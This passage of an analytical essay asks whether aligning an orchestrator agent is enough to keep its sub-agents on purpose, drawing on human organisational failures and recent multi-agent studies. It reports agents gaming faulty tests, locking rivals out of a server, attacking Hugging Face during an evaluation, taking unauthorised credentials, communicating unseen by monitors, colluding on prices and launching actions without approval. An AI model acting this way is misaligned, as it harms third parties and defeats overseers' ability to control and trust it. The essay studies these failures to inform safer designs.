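Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each one could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread among English hospitals in a similar way.

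How long the habit of cheating lasts is less clear. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so one model's good result doesn't show that the same company's other models won't copy cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

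No orchestrator took part. An automatic check determined what was accepted, and it had the same weakness as a manager who looks only at the number. The agents didn't gather any resources.

### Agents that share a queue or a server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several tests of larger and less orderly groups. In one, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups received no particular structure, some received a list of roles, and others had a "CEO" agent whose assignments the rest were told to follow. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing controls and steep learning curves.

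The test included an orchestrator, but it doesn't show that orchestrators are useless. Anthropic thinks current models have poor taste in games, and an orchestrator with the same poor taste could hardly have corrected the other agents. The test also didn't show proxy pursuit or accumulation. Some of the newer models avoided conflicting code changes mainly by working on separate files, so the agents hardly worked together.

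In another test, agents without an orchestrator had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Their behavior resembles that of Soviet factories that hoarded steel because others were hoarding it. But the agents were trying to finish their assigned jobs, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them ended up with more capacity than it needed. The test shows how a resource can become overloaded without any agent trying to accumulate it.

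The most hostile behavior came from agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic put three copies of a model on a shared server and told each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately interfering. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own and in many runs locked the others out of the server. Locking the others out gave an agent control that nobody had granted it, which is some evidence of resource accumulation, though the agent took control only to finish its task.

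The outcome depended on the model. Each model was run 120 times. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of their runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even Mythos 5 agents sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. The agents had no orchestrator, and a competent one could have prevented the fight by choosing one language at the start. The test therefore shows what can happen without coordination, but not what agents do when an orchestrator gives them consistent tasks.

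Two other tests concern what a coordinator can learn from others. In the first, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Each agent knew some facts the others didn't, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong answer. An agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, but groups using other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time. Agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press it once the others agreed on an answer.

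The second test comes closer to the position of an aligned orchestrator with an unreliable sub-agent. One agent made decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. This is encouraging for capable orchestrators, but the scouts followed a script. Unlike the officials in Riazan, they couldn't adapt their lies or agree on a story, and the deciding agent didn't assign them any work. The test measured whether an agent can detect false reports, so it doesn't show proxy pursuit or accumulation.

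### The agents that tried to pass OpenAI's evaluation

In July 2026, a large group of agents pursued a proxy, a passing score, and accumulated resources during an OpenAI test that was not designed to study teamwork. The company was testing how well several of its models could hack into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them went on to attack the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They copied one another's methods and reasoning, and took login credentials and access that nobody had authorized. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning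 on these evaluations, and estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

The impossible tasks resemble the 14-day target at the veterans' clinics. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring. This did not improve their scores.

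OpenAI had not appointed an orchestrator for the group, but one agent took on the role and handed out hundreds of assignments. Many were aimed at deceiving the scoring system, so the agent was certainly not aligned. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, calls the arrangement a hierarchy that emerged among equals, but cautions that there is no evidence the agent could enforce its orders. Some agents refused to join. Others had doubts but set them aside when another agent told them to go ahead.

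*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents most often joined the attack to find out how the scoring worked, though some wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. This goes further than a Soviet director hoarding spare steel, because these agents were collecting resources for no particular task. But Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group as a whole kept to the unambitious goal of passing the evaluation. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will take resources to meet a proxy goal than that they seek resources for their own sake.

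METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The models also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In a later test, adding the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation.

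## Whether aligning only the orchestrator would be enough

OpenAI's agents had no aligned agent above them, so their attack on Hugging Face can't show what one would have achieved. Many human organizations did have sincere people at the top, and their record suggests an argument about orchestrators:

1. Aligned leaders have often failed to keep their units working toward the purpose.
2. They failed because they had to delegate the work and judge it by incomplete measures and reports.
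3. An aligned orchestrator also has to delegate work and judge it by incomplete measures and reports.
4. Therefore, an aligned orchestrator may also fail to keep its sub-agents working toward the purpose.

### Does the human record carry over?

The first premise is true of many documented cases, such as the failed ban on false appointment dates at the veterans' clinics. But inspectors and historians tend to study scandals, so these cases don't show how often leaders fail, and the Forest Service shows that leaders can succeed. The argument still holds because it concludes only that an aligned orchestrator may fail. It doesn't support the stronger claim that one usually would.

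The second premise is weaker because it leaves out what the units wanted. Veterans' schedulers wanted to stay off a supervisor's list, and Soviet directors wanted their bonuses. In most of the formal models of hierarchy, if subordinates fully share the leader's aims, the only problem left is control loss through misunderstanding. So the argument depends heavily on whether anything in an AI organization has the effect that bonuses and careers have in a human one.

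| Cause of trouble in human units | What is different for sub-agents | What could still cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and fear of blame | They have no pension, promotion or rank | Habits from training |
| Bonuses for measured results | They have no salary | Training that rewarded measurable results |
| Reports that omit bad news | The orchestrator may be able to read their full records | Too many records, or a design that passes on only summaries |
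| Instructions that weaken on the way down | The orchestrator can pass on the whole task word for word | Narrow sub-tasks that leave out the purpose |
| Staff who are hard to dismiss | The orchestrator may restart or replace them at once | A replacement that runs on the same model |
| Status that comes with a bigger budget | They gain no status | Access and computing time that help to finish a task |

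Training is the closest equivalent to a bonus. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes much of the skill of today's agents to techniques such as training on results that a program can verify. Such training has the same weakness as paying teachers for test scores. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the original through the testing interface, copied it and received a high reward. A sub-agent trained this way may already be inclined to pursue proxies when it gets its first assignment, even if the orchestrator doesn't reward this.

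Training may also outweigh the role that the orchestrator assigns. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models sub-agents that must infer what their role requires from their instructions. Suppose one is meant to be a strict checker and another a quick estimator. If training gives them nearly the same assumptions about both roles, and their instructions hardly distinguish the roles, they will nearly always act alike. When they act alike but their roles call for different actions, at least one of them is wrong. The paper proves this for idealized reasoners, and language models may not infer their roles this way, but the result suggests that an orchestrator should explain how the roles differ.

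Because sub-agents have no careers, the orchestrator also loses a means of control. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, random checks keep a worker honest because the worker would lose a lot if caught. A sub-agent may lose nothing it cares about when the orchestrator replaces it. Suppose 20 of 100 sub-tasks contain faults and the orchestrator checks ten at random. It will find about two of the faulty ones, and its checks may do nothing to prevent the other 18. The orchestrator may therefore have to check much more of the work than a human manager would.

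An orchestrator can read faster than a manager, but sub-agents also work faster than staff. In the OpenAI incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An orchestrator that reads each record separately can also miss how the parts fit together. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one sub-agent that assumes the fiscal year ends in December while another assumes March. Each agent's work may look fine until someone adds their figures together.

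### Agents that learned to take orders

An orchestrator depends on sub-agents doing what it asks, so developers have good reason to train them to cooperate. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this kind of training played an important role in the July incident. OpenAI had trained agents to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator, and they deferred to other agents that had no authority over them.

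OpenAI's claim in its public account is somewhat narrower. It believes that agents began to communicate without permission because they generalized from training in which they were allowed to work together. It also says that agents didn't consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, but it doesn't directly attribute this to sub-agent training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying the main model was trained to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration." The explanation is plausible, but other features of the training could have contributed. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in a separate test, and thinks it would help to know whether Anthropic trains sub-agents similarly.

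If the explanation is right, obedient sub-agents only partly help an aligned orchestrator. They will follow its corrections, but they may also follow any other agent that sounds as if it is in charge. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. But a sub-agent that is too distrustful to let other agents change its task may also ignore a legitimate correction.

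### The case for relying on the orchestrator

A capable orchestrator could avoid many of the mistakes that human leaders made. It could include the purpose in every assignment, test results in ways the sub-agents don't know about, and give a doubtful sub-task to a second agent. A minister can't staff a hospital with people who share the minister's values, but an orchestrator can come much closer by running copies of itself.

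The Inspecting Intelligence blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* makes a version of this argument. Human developers face two hard problems: shaping what a new mind wants and overseeing a mind more capable than their own. An orchestrator that delegates to copies of itself faces neither. The copies are no more capable than it is, so the post concludes that standard methods of oversight should be enough. It acknowledges that copies can still behave differently because they have different instructions and have seen different things, and that each copy might have preferences about itself in particular.

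Those differences matter more than the argument suggests. Shen and colleagues found that a team of copies of one model could behave much less ethically than the model did alone. A copy that knows only about a financial projection may never think about the borrowers, even if it would have cared about them had it seen the whole job. The copies argument is therefore a good answer to the worry that sub-agents have different values, but it does little to address the worry that they see too little of the task.

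Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray one another, they all switched to betrayal at the same time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the standard results on combining judgments assume independent errors, but language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says it is "no longer a conjecture" that agents built on the same model may fail together.

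This limits how much an orchestrator gains by asking copies to check one another. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults. Three independent reviewers would all miss the same fault only 0.1 percent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But if every copy of a model is unable to recognize the same 4 percent of faults, adding more copies can't bring the miss rate below 4 percent. An orchestrator that runs on the same model can't recognize those faults either.

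### Good aims, information and power

People who say that aligning the orchestrator is enough may be imagining orchestrators that differ in what they can see and do. If the sub-agent that scores applicants in the loan assessment system starts to mark down people from poor neighborhoods, an orchestrator that has good aims but sees only the scores will probably accept them. One that can also read the sub-agent's work may notice the problem, but it can act only if it has the power to reject the scores, change the method or replace the sub-agent.

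Some definitions of corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent accepts human correction, include part of this power. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses one that requires any sub-agents the agent builds to obey shutdown commands too. But developers would then have to establish how the sub-agents behave before they could call the orchestrator corrigible, so they would have to examine more than one agent.

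Leaders' power to intervene is of limited use if they don't know what is going wrong. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the unauthorized message board. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and let the evaluations resume. By July 8, agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up another board. An orchestrator that restarts its sub-agents without knowing why they went wrong could easily get the same result.

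Some designs deliberately keep information from the managing agents. In the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built, a manager receives only the approved result, even if the work took three attempts. This spares the manager irrelevant detail, which makes sense for ordinary errors. But the manager can't tell whether the third attempt fixed the fault or merely got past the reviewer.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

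*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that even if developers went further and made every agent corrigible, the group might not be. In the paper's model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent is corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by deciding for itself.

An agent that isn't sure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person will usually stop a harmful action. But people make mistakes. If the action is really worth u, the person approves it with probability

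e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

So an agent waits if it is uncertain enough and otherwise decides for itself. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

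In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign were certain not to run, either agent would therefore ask the manager before launching. If both run, they share a budget, and together they are worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each cell below gives the value agent 1 expects, followed by the value agent 2 expects.

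| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 launches, agent 1 loses least by launching too. If agent 1 asked the manager first, the manager could run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to do harm. Agent 2 has the same worry about campaign 1. If the agents don't choose at random, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

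The model has two agents and one person, who knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. Everyone receives the same real payoff, though the agents may disagree about what it will be. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows the other's. They choose at the same time and can't communicate.

Under these assumptions, the problem disappears for any number of agents if the values of their actions simply add up. But a small departure from additivity can bring it back. Suppose each campaign is worth 0.4 on average and running both earns an extra 0.15. If one campaign is going to run anyway, the other adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so its agent launches without asking. This can happen even if both agents hold the same beliefs, so using copies of one model wouldn't rule it out.

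Agrawal and colleagues leave hierarchies to future work, so their result doesn't directly show what an orchestrator could achieve, but the example gives some idea. Suppose an orchestrator makes the agents commit in turn. If agent 1 goes first, it does best to ask, because agent 2 will then ask too, and agent 1 expects 0.39 instead of −0.10. If agent 2 goes first, both still launch. An orchestrator with good aims could therefore solve the problem or leave it unchanged, depending on whether it understood the agents' beliefs. A simpler solution, if the orchestrator has the power, would be to prevent either agent from launching without approval.

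### Checkers and rivals

Gujarat's regulator got truthful audits by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, without having to find more honest ones. Some designers similarly want to make AI organizations reliable through their structure.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts the text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software enforces these limits, so the third agent can't look at the sources even if another agent tells it to. Over 474 tasks, the checker classed 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. In one case, the system was given an impossible task and made things up in its first attempts, but after five rounds it refused and proposed alternatives. This is a better outcome than in the veterans' clinics, where staff with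 an impossible target changed the records.

Waites presents these results as observations, not as a controlled experiment, and all the agents came from one family of models. The 52 percent figure is also based on the checker's own judgments, so it can't be used to work out how many fabrications the checker missed or how many honest drafts it rejected.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at the company Isotopes AI give their agents opposed roles. Planners set the standards before the work begins, and critics can veto any work that doesn't meet them. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents they judge, which should reduce shared blind spots. In one test, the system had to match invoices to a company's expense records. A critic found that invoice numbers, dates and amounts were missing and sent the work back. The system eventually matched eight of the nine invoices, and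 the ninth was awaiting payment.

The company reports that the system catches over 90 percent of errors before users see them, at an extra cost of 38.6 percent. It is describing its own product, and the 90 percent figure is hard to establish because unnoticed errors can't be counted. The design is sensible, but the planner also writes the standards that the critics apply. If the planner leaves part of the purpose out of those standards, a critic may apply them faithfully and still approve work that neglects that part.

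Ye and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They had teams of agents revise their work using feedback either from the team's own model or from a small separate model they had trained to find the mistakes that caused failures. Across three older Claude models and six sets of problems, the separate model's feedback led to better results in 15 of 18 comparisons. The benefit may have come more from the training than from using a separate model. The problems were in subjects such as programming, mathematics and physics, so the study measured the agents' competence, not whether they served a wider purpose.

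Agents assigned to compete may also start cooperating. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that debate between AI agents is a useful safeguard only if they remain opponents and don't come to share a goal. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without one, by watching a public list. An orchestrator that appoints a critic therefore has to check that it continues to criticize.

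The most encouraging evidence for orchestrators comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarize. The researchers made some agents in a team faulty and compared ways of organizing the team. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent in two other structures, which suggests that hierarchy can help contain bad work. Adding agents that challenged or inspected the work recovered up to 96.4 percent of the errors. But planted errors are probably easier to catch than flaws in the work of an agent trying to satisfy the reviewer.

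### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of the experiments discussed so far changes the orchestrator's alignment and nothing else. Srinivasan and colleagues and Ying and colleagues, for example, used the same model for the manager and the workers. A better test would vary three things separately:

- **The orchestrator's aims.** Researchers would train two versions of one model, one to pursue the real purpose and the other to maximize the reported score. They would first confirm that the two are equally capable when working alone.
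- **The sub-agents' aims.** Some teams would have sub-agents that pursue the purpose, and others would have sub-agents that pursue the score.
- **The orchestrator's information and power.** In some teams it would see only summaries. In others it could read full records, run hidden tests and replace sub-agents.

This gives eight kinds of team. Some tasks should have faulty tests and others should be impossible, since these conditions caused much of the harm in the human cases and in the OpenAI incident. Researchers would judge the results by a measure that no agent could see, such as how well a treatment program does on new patients. They would separately record any computing time or access that an agent took beyond what its task needed. They would need about 200 runs of each kind of team, or 1,600 in total, to reliably tell a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent.

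The most important teams are those with an aligned orchestrator and sub-agents that pursue the score.

| How these teams perform | What it would mean for such tasks |
|---|---|
| As well as fully aligned teams, even when the orchestrator sees only summaries | Aligning the orchestrator is enough |
| As well as fully aligned teams, but only when the orchestrator has full records and the power to correct | Good aims are enough only with information and power |
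| Worse than fully aligned teams even then | The sub-agents also need alignment or independent checks |
| No better than teams whose orchestrator pursues the score | The orchestrator's aims make little difference |

The second and third results seem most likely. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the team needed a safety lead as well as a manager's review. The answer may also depend on the task, since an orchestrator can check a sum more easily than a medical judgment. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with sub-agents more capable than the orchestrator, because the copies argument assumes that sub-agents are no more capable than it is.
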